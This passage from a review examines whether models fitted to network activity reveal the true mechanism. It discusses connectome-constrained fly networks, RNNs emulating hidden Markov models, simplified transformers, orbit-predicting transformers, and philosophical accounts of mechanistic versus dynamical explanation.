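A connectome does not specify the properties of individual neurons. Two neurons with identical connections may differ in their gain, how strongly they respond to a given input, or in their threshold, how much input they need before they respond at all. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with simulated networks. They trained a model to match the activity of a sample of neurons in a ground-truth network. The model had the same connections as that network but different gains and thresholds.

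An earlier account of the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2024), reports that the connections were often not enough to determine the dynamics, even for a network known to perform a specific task. A simple memory circuit shows why. Suppose each of N neurons receives the average activity of the population and multiplies it by its own gain gᵢ:

```
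τ dzᵢ/dt = −zᵢ + gᵢ · (z₁ + … + z_N) / N
```

Averaging over the neurons shows that the population's activity decays with time constant τ/(1 − ḡ), where ḡ is the average gain. With the same connections, the memory lasts 10τ if ḡ is 0.9 and 100τ if ḡ is 0.99.

Recording a few neurons resolved much of this ambiguity in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations. The fitted models could then predict the activity of unrecorded neurons much better than chance, including in networks based on two fruit fly connectomes, one for the larva's movement circuit and one for the adult's sense of direction. Without the connectome, these predictions failed.

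The number of neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on its size. In the memory circuit above, the slow decay of a single neuron's activity reveals ḡ, whether the circuit has a hundred neurons or a million. It doesn't reveal the gains of the other neurons, so their individual levels of activity remain uncertain. The choice of neurons also matters, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which ones would improve predictions most.

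For some circuits, a connectome could also prevent the false attractors that come from recording too few neurons. If each stage of a feedforward chain is a single neuron, the map contains no loops, so all the eigenvalues of the weight matrix stay at 0 whatever the gains are. No fit constrained by the map can then turn the chain into a line attractor. But Qian and colleagues spread each stage of their chain over all 500 neurons. A map showing only which of those neurons connect would be full of loops, and identifying the chain would require the signs and precise strengths of the connections.

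### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Connectomes usually contain less information than these simulations used. According to the review *Connectomes*, modelers have to use the predicted neurotransmitter to infer whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, and errors in that prediction carry over into the simulated dynamics. They estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, although the relation is probably nonlinear. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's fitted models started with the correct connectivity, so their results don't show how well the method would tolerate such errors.

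The brain can also change its dynamics without changing its wiring. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* lists neuromodulation, electrical synapses and glia (cells that support neurons) among the other influences on neural activity. If a neuromodulator raised the average gain in the memory circuit from 0.9 to 0.99, the memory would last ten times as long, even if no synapse changed. A model fitted to recordings from one state could give the wrong time constant for another, so researchers would need recordings from both.

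Unknown inputs are a problem even in the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring researchers know unusually well. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* treats the neurons that control forward and backward movement as a small core driven by many others. In this model, much of the worm's seemingly random switching between directions is a response to input from those other neurons. A model of the core alone could reproduce the same switches only through noise or the core's own dynamics.

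A connectome does show which neurons could supply such inputs. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore suggest using it to identify the sensory populations in a recording, giving their activity to the model as input, and using the model to predict only the activity of downstream neurons. They see a chance to try this on a real larval zebrafish whose whole brain has been recorded, once that animal's synapse-level connectome is available. But the recording would not capture every signal that reaches the brain. Smells, sounds and touch could still drive the activity, and the model might wrongly represent their effects as the circuit's own dynamics.

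## Artificial networks whose behavior a simpler model matches

With an artificial network, unlike a brain, researchers control every input and can read every weight and the activity of every unit. If a simpler model reproduces the network's behavior, they can check directly whether the model also describes how the network works.

### A network trained to jump between states

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, made this check for a model that researchers often use to divide natural behavior into separate states. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it produces an output, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then stays or jumps to another state with fixed probabilities. The simplest one in the study had two states:

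| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Chance of jumping per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 99% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| State B | 0% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

Torre and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce the same kind of sequence:

```
h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + V x(t))     activity of the units
y(t) = A h(t)                      scores for the three outputs
```

Here x(t) is fresh Gaussian noise at every step, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network then picks an output at random, favoring those with high scores. Since no single sequence is correct, the researchers compared whole batches of sequences. Their training measure, the Sinkhorn divergence, matches each sequence from the network with similar ones from the hidden Markov model and adds up the remaining differences.

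They did this for six hidden Markov models with two to five states. The match improved with more noise inputs. The networks they chose for closer study had 150 units and 100 noise inputs, and matched the hidden Markov model nearly as well as two batches from that model matched each other. The networks also reproduced how often each output occurred, how often the output changed, and which output tended to follow which.

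### One orbit instead of two wells

When Torre and colleagues turned off the noise, activity from every starting state went to the same fixed point, so the noise was not pushing activity between separate stable fixed points, one for each hidden state. With the noise on, activity in the two-state network moved around a closed orbit, always in the same direction. It moved slowly through two regions, one for each common output, and quickly between them.

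The weights showed how the crossings start. There are two large groups of neurons, about 70 in all, and each group excites itself and inhibits the other. While activity lingers in a slow region, noise builds up in these groups and brings three "kick neurons" close to their firing threshold. A small fluctuation can then switch the kick neurons on, and they push the activity out of the region. From there the path is almost deterministic. Three other kick neurons start the return crossing.

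When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or removed the noise to the group that drives them, the activity stayed in one region. Doubling either one made the activity overshoot the other region. Similar changes to neurons outside the circuit did not stop the switching, so the evidence for this mechanism is causal.

The form of the network's equation helps explain why it has only one fixed point. The equation has no constant term, so doubling both the activity and the noise doubles the next activity. If a nonzero state were a fixed point without noise, every positive multiple of it would be one too. The network therefore cannot have two isolated wells without noise, however it is trained.

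This argument does not apply when the noise is on. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the noise, so a unit that receives only noise of standard deviation σ has an average activity of about 0.4σ, which provides a steady input to the rest of the network. Under these normal conditions, the slow regions are locally stable and have different output probabilities. The two hidden states therefore correspond to real structure in the network that a search for fixed points without noise would miss.

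The hidden Markov model is a worse guide to the number of states in the network. Networks trained on chains of three, four or five states formed no additional slow regions. They produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the output weights aligned with the orbit. A five-state model could therefore describe a network's outputs very well even though the network did not have five internal states.

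The model also misdescribes the jumps, because its chance of leaving a state stays the same however long it has been there, while the network's depends on how much noise has built up. Torre and colleagues call the switching "quasi-periodic", which suggests more regular timing than the model has. Most of their measures could not detect this difference. A network that switched exactly every 20 steps would have the same output frequencies, rate of change and step-to-step probabilities as the two-state model. Comparing whole sequences could detect it, and the close match suggests that any difference in timing is small. A histogram of the time between switches would be a more direct test.

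### Simplified transformers

Researchers can also simplify part of a network, put it back and see whether the network's behavior changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). In these networks, each position in a sequence can draw on information from earlier positions through a process called attention. Each position has a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and it draws most on the positions whose keys best match its query.

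The transformers learned to predict closing brackets in strings such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer computed the nesting depth of each position, and the second used this depth to find that open bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries in a transformer's second layer by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most, or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified transformer made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. On more deeply nested strings, the original was right about 75%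 of the time, and a version with eight dimensions failed in some cases that the original got right.

The simplified vectors kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That is enough to tell the levels apart when brackets are nested two deep. When they are nested three deep, the first and third levels are both odd, so a model with only this feature could close the wrong bracket.

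Another simplification had the opposite effect. When each position drew only on its best match, the simplified transformer did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original.

The problem also occurred in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was an attention component that seems to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But more deeply nested Java code didn't increase disagreement, so new inputs don't always reveal a bad simplification.

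A likely cause is that the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that affect the output most, as in Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity memory networks.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

In the next case, a transformer is the model fitted to the motion of planets around a star. The true mechanism is Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between a planet and its star as F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

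Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a new task, predicting forces. They reasoned that it should need only a few examples if it had learned Newtonian mechanics.

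Vafa and colleagues first gave their model 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

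The transformer failed even though the fine-tuning data included two force values from each test system, so only the distance still varied. Without those values, it might have failed simply because the force depends on the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from a light planet's orbit. The transformer also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer used separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They found something similar in a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. To predict legal moves, a network only has to distinguish between boards whose legal moves differ.

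In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with an unrelated random vector for each bin. It had to learn from data which bins were neighbors, and it did so imperfectly. A linear readout of position from the learned vectors had an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate.

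Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to the past positions. What these transformers represented depended on how many past positions they received:

| Past positions available | R² for reading out force | R² for reading out the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When given 100 positions, the transformer seems to use a method closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's laws. It also predicted more accurately than the model with Newton's mechanism, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the model without that mechanism.

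The high score for force with two positions is weaker evidence than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, acceleration is approximately

```
(next position − 2 · current position + previous position) / Δt²
```

A transformer that receives the last two positions and predicts the next one well has most of the information needed to read out force linearly, even if it never uses a law of gravity.

Another objection is that fine-tuning changes the thing it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared a linear readout with fine-tuning on new solar systems. The linear readout from the unchanged transformer had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and the fine-tuned network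 had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova. The linear readout of energy was poor, as it should have been, but after fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71, apparently because the networks had learned to predict energy during the fine-tuning itself.

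These objections do not fully overturn the original result. Being able to read force from the transformer's activity doesn't show that the transformer uses force, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what the transformer would use when learning something new. But their test is poor evidence about what the transformer contained before fine-tuning.

### Networks that solve one task in different ways

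Torre and colleagues found the same kind of orbit in every network they analyzed, but networks trained on other tasks have varied more. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same task. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms also differed internally, although most training runs produced a largely independent group of neurons for the slow theta rhythm.

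Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this variety in 3,400 networks. The four tasks were storing bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing sine waves and tracking position. Training stopped at the same level of error for every network on a given task. To compare two networks, the researchers fitted a linear rule to the activity of each, in a space with extra dimensions, and calculated

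```
distance = smallest value of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C
```

Here A₁ and A₂ are the matrices of the two linear rules. The distance depends on the settings of the method, so it can show what brings networks closer together but not how different their mechanisms are in absolute terms. It can also be small even when the difference matters, because a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 can greatly change the time constant.

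In a later summary, also titled *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe what narrowed the spread:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on trials of double length or with a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
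| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favoring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

In feature learning, a network reshapes its activity during training to suit the task instead of relying mostly on its random starting weights. Its effects show that networks with similar dynamics on familiar trials can behave differently on new ones.

Ordinary training favors some solutions over others, so networks can agree even when a task has several good solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for finding others, which trains networks one after another and penalizes each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks. The new networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without fixed-point attractors, holding information in activity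 patterns that kept changing. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions.

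## Whether a model that predicts also explains

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a model that predicts activity accurately, but has the wrong mechanism, explains anything. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives the example of Ptolemy's models, which predicted the paths of the planets through the night sky but did not explain them. Other philosophers hold that the right kind of prediction is enough for explanation. Much of the dispute concerns a simple model of finger movement.

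### The finger model and the law-based account

When people move both index fingers rhythmically at the same pace, they tend to settle into either an in-phase pattern, in which matching muscles in the two hands contract together, or an antiphase pattern, in which they alternate. If the pace increases, antiphase movement tends to switch suddenly to in-phase movement, but the opposite switch does not occur.

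In 1985 Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this behavior with one equation. Its variable φ, the relative phase, measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

```
dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ
```

The model has fixed points at φ = 0 (in phase), where the slope is −(a + 4b), and at φ = π (antiphase), where it is a − 4b. If a and b are positive, in-phase movement is always stable, but antiphase movement is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. In the model, a faster pace means a lower b/a, so the antiphase pattern becomes unstable once the pace is high enough. Slowing down makes it stable again, but fingers already moving in phase stay in phase.

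The equation also has less obvious consequences. With a = 1, a small disturbance of antiphase movement decays with a time constant of 1/3 when b is 1 and 5 when b is 0.3, so recovery should take 15 times as long just before the switch. Adding a constant to the equation represents a difference between the two limbs and makes one lead the other. If the constant is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the lead is about 4 degrees for in-phase movement and 12 degrees for antiphase movement.

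Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, consider this a genuine explanation, although the equation mentions no nerves or muscles. They treat such equations as similar to laws, from which the behavior follows once the conditions are known. Hempel and Oppenheim's classic account similarly holds that explaining an event means deriving it from a law and the circumstances. Walmsley (2008), in *Explanation in dynamical cognitive science*, argues that the finger model fits Hempel and Oppenheim's account.

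Stepp and colleagues argue that a good dynamical model also predicts unobserved cases, suggests new experiments and describes different phenomena in the same way. Researchers have applied extended versions of the finger equation to handedness, learning, speech and coordination between two people.

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, write that a model suffices as an explanation if it accurately describes the observed behavior and correctly predicts what would have happened in different circumstances. In an experiment they describe, two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers at a comfortable pace. Their movements synchronized when both had their eyes open and drifted apart when they closed them. The explanation needs only one parameter, whether the eyes are open, and leaves out how light reaches the retina and how the brain moves the fingers.

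Chemero and Silberstein think that the same system can have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation, and that neither is more fundamental. They deny that the mechanistic explanation has to come first.

### The demand for a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, reply that a model without a mechanism only redescribes the behavior. They require a mapping from model to mechanism in which the model's variables correspond to parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

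The finger model does not meet this requirement. The relative phase is a relation between two fingers, not a component of whatever coordinates them, and the parameters a and b do not represent properties of any identified part of the nervous system. On this view, the equation precisely describes the behavior that still needs to be explained.

A common objection is that this standard would also disqualify the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver (2023) reply in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the law helps explain why a balloon pops when someone heats it with a hair dryer, because it correctly relates the effect to its cause. But it can't explain why gases expand when heated, since that is the regularity it describes. Explaining that requires some information about the molecules.

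It is less clear how much information a mechanistic explanation needs. Kaplan wrote in 2011 that adding relevant details about the mechanism improves an explanation. Siegel and Craver say the mapping requirement only separates models that reveal something about the mechanism from models that reveal nothing. They say it does not require all the details or imply that more are always better.

Kaplan and Craver's requirement does not exclude differential equations either. Zednik (2011) argues in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* that some dynamical explanations are mechanistic, because researchers use the mathematics to describe complex and widely distributed mechanisms. A fitted model could therefore meet the requirement, but only if its variables and their interactions correspond to something in the circuit.

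### Explaining why different neurons behave alike

An explanation may sometimes work because it leaves out the mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, discusses neurons with class I excitability, which start firing at a very low rate and fire faster as the input current increases. They occur in animals as different as rats and crustaceans. Their ion channels vary greatly, with more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, so no single molecular mechanism can explain why they all respond this way.

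The explanation comes from a theorem that Ermentrout and Kopell published in 1986. In models of these neurons, the resting state is a stable fixed point on a closed loop, and there is an unstable fixed point elsewhere on the loop. As the input grows, the two points meet and disappear. The state then travels around the loop, and each trip is one spike. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that one can transform any model in this family into the same equation:

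```
dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r
```

Here θ is the position on the loop and r represents the input. The neuron rests when r is negative and fires when r is positive, at a rate of √r/π in the equation's units of time. The rate therefore rises smoothly from zero as r increases, and quadrupling r doubles it.

Ross argues that this explanation does not meet the mechanists' requirement, because θ summarizes the behavior of the whole neuron and r is an input from outside it. The mechanists reply that finding the same pattern in many systems only leaves more to explain. That reply is reasonable if the question is how one rat neuron fires, but it does not address why such different neurons fire alike.

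Ross concedes that the equation by itself might only describe the behavior. Explaining it also requires the derivation, which shows that removing the molecular details does not change the type of behavior. Fitting the same equation to a recording would not show this.

### Prediction and intervention

A falling barometer reading predicts a storm. But forcing the needle down does not cause a storm, because air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The interventionist account of explanation, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, separates explanation from prediction by requiring an explanation to correctly describe what would happen to one thing if someone changed another.

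Woodward (2014), in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, applies this account to neuroscience. On his view, a network model that leaves out most neural details may still explain how people retrieve a memory from a partial cue, provided that it captures the real dependencies in the brain.

Siegel and Craver accept this test of causal relevance, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Their remaining objection is that the test alone does not distinguish explaining an effect by its cause from explaining how a mechanism works.

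### Four verdicts on one wrong model

The line attractor fitted to a feedforward chain shows where these accounts differ. Suppose the chain has 100 stages, each with time constant τ, and all of them receive the input. If trials last 10τ, a model with a single variable for the total activity fits very well with a time constant of about 95τ. A researcher would probably call this model an approximate line attractor.

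The table shows how much of the added activity remains after different interventions:

| Intervention | Time since | Left in the chain | Left in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input to all stages | 10τ | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary input to all stages | 100τ | 4% | 35% |
| Push on the first stage only | 50τ | 100% | 59% |
| Push on the last stage only | 10τ | less than 0.01% | 90% |

How long activity lasts in the chain depends on the stage where it starts. The fitted model has no stages, so it predicts the same decay wherever the activity starts.

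On the law-based account, whether a model explains depends on which unobserved cases it must predict. Stepp and colleagues illustrate their standard with a model in which the cycle of light and dark drives the body's daily rhythms. That model can predict how the rhythms would respond to a new driving pattern. The line attractor passes a similar test, because it predicts the chain's response to any new sequence of ordinary inputs almost perfectly for up to 10τ. By this standard, it explains the activity in short trials, even though the chain has no line attractor.

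The model would fail if a defender also required correct predictions for longer delays and for pushes on single stages, but a researcher with only ordinary recordings can't check those cases. Requiring unification doesn't help either. Researchers have proposed line attractors for eye position, decisions and aggression, so adding the chain to the list would look like a success.

For a mechanist, whether the model explains depends on the question. It correctly traces high activity now to the input that arrived 5τ ago, much as the gas law traces its effect to the hair dryer. But it doesn't explain how the circuit keeps the activity going, because it relies on feedback and the chain has none. Kaplan has said a model needs only one variable and one dependency that correspond to the mechanism. The fitted model meets this standard in one respect, since its variable matches a real total that the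 input raises. A model can therefore partly match the mechanism and still be wrong in its most important claim, which here is that feedback sustains the activity.

The minimal-model account of Ross also rejects the line attractor, because nobody derived it from the chain. Fitting finds the closest model in a chosen family, whether or not the circuit belongs to that family. But a derivation can explain something else, namely why a chain and a line attractor both integrate. Let S be the total activity of 100 neurons, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the line attractor's weights:

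```
chain:            τ dS/dt = 100 u − z₁₀₀
line attractor:   τ dS/dt = 100 u − (1 − λ) S
```

In both circuits, the loss is small compared with the total, so over short periods both follow τ dS/dt ≈ 100 u, which makes S a running total of the input. This equation explains what the circuits have in common and shows that their shared behavior doesn't depend on the wiring. It holds only while little activity has leaked away, so it can't support a claim about stable states.

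The interventionist test has a separate result for each row of the table. The model correctly predicts the effect of changing the ordinary input in a short trial, but it gets the other three interventions wrong. This test is the most useful of the four approaches for fitted models because researchers must state which changes their model covers. It also suits the best evidence available from real brains, which comes from stimulation. O'Shea and colleagues found that a model fitted to ordinary activity in monkeys predicted the effects of stimulation. The false line attractor would fail that test if the stimulation were well targeted.

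### When the wiring does not matter

The best defense of fitted models is that they describe the computation rather than the wiring. Many different circuits can carry out the same computation, which philosophers call multiple realization. Chemero and Silberstein say that one set of dynamics can describe systems with very different causal details. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends computational explanation as distinct from mechanistic explanation. Frances Egan argues that one can explain a cognitive ability without an account of the neural mechanism, by stating which mathematical function the system computes and how computing it serves the ability in the system's normal environment.

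Two pairs of neurons show when this defense works. In one pair the neurons excite each other, and in the other they inhibit each other. Activity is measured relative to a baseline, so it can be negative:

```
excitation:   τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 0.9 z₂      τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ + 0.9 z₁
inhibition:   τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ − 0.9 z₂      τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ − 0.9 z₁
```

In the first pair, the sum of the two activities decays with a time constant of 10τ and their difference with a time constant of about 0.5τ. In the second pair, these time constants are swapped. Reversing the sign of z₂ turns one set of equations into the other, so the flow fields differ only by a change of coordinates.

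Suppose a researcher fits a latent model to either pair and reports one slow pattern and one fast one. The report is correct for both pairs, and the model correctly predicts how each pair recovers from a push. The model does not show whether the neurons excite or inhibit each other, but it would be wrong only if the researcher claimed that it did.

The same defense does not work for the line attractor fitted to the chain, because their flow fields differ. Every pattern in the chain has the time constant τ, and no change of coordinates can turn τ into 95τ. The circuits also differ in ways that matter for memory, such as how long it lasts and which disturbances erase it. The fitted model is therefore wrong about the dynamics, which a latent dynamics model is supposed to describe.

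A defender could make an even weaker claim, that the computation is only the running total of past inputs, not the flow field that produces it. That claim is true of both circuits in short trials, and on Egan's view it might explain a good deal. But it leaves out attractors, fixed points and time constants. Researchers could have reached it by checking whether the activity follows that total, without searching the fitted model for fixed points.

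The model's flow field may also match the system's only in the region that the recording covers, as with the Duffing models trained on one basin. Multiple realization does not excuse this error, because the model and the system would respond differently if pushed into the other basin.

Anyone who defends a model this way also has to specify which system it describes. Chemero and Silberstein allow a single dynamical system to include brain, body and environment, and their example of synchronized fingers includes two people. On this view, a flow field that describes the motor cortex, thalamus and arm together can be a good explanation of reaching, even if the cortex does not produce the rotation by itself.

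### Fitted models as hypotheses

Another response is that fitted models are meant to suggest mechanisms for experiments to test, not to explain anything. Craver lists designing experiments among the uses of models that do not explain, and Stepp and colleagues value dynamical models partly as guides to discovery. In the work on the mouse hypothalamus, for example, researchers used the fitted line attractor to choose which neurons to stimulate, and it correctly predicted that activity would accumulate from pulse to pulse.

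*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a behavior, from how-actually models, which describe the real ones. Between them are how-plausibly models, which vary in realism. Weiskopf points out that inspecting a model does not show where it belongs on this scale. The same line attractor could be a how-possibly model before an experiment and a how-actually model afterward, without any change to its equations.

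Treating a fitted model as a hypothesis is sensible, but it requires more than a change of wording. If a chain and a line attractor fit a recording equally well, the fit is not evidence for one over the other. Researchers should therefore present the chain as a rival and choose an experiment for which the two predictions differ, such as stimulating only the last stage of the chain.

The choice of model family also affects which hypotheses researchers test. If their models are too small to contain a long chain, they may spend years testing different kinds of attractor. A fitted model used only to generate hypotheses can be wrong, but the method should be able to produce the correct hypothesis.
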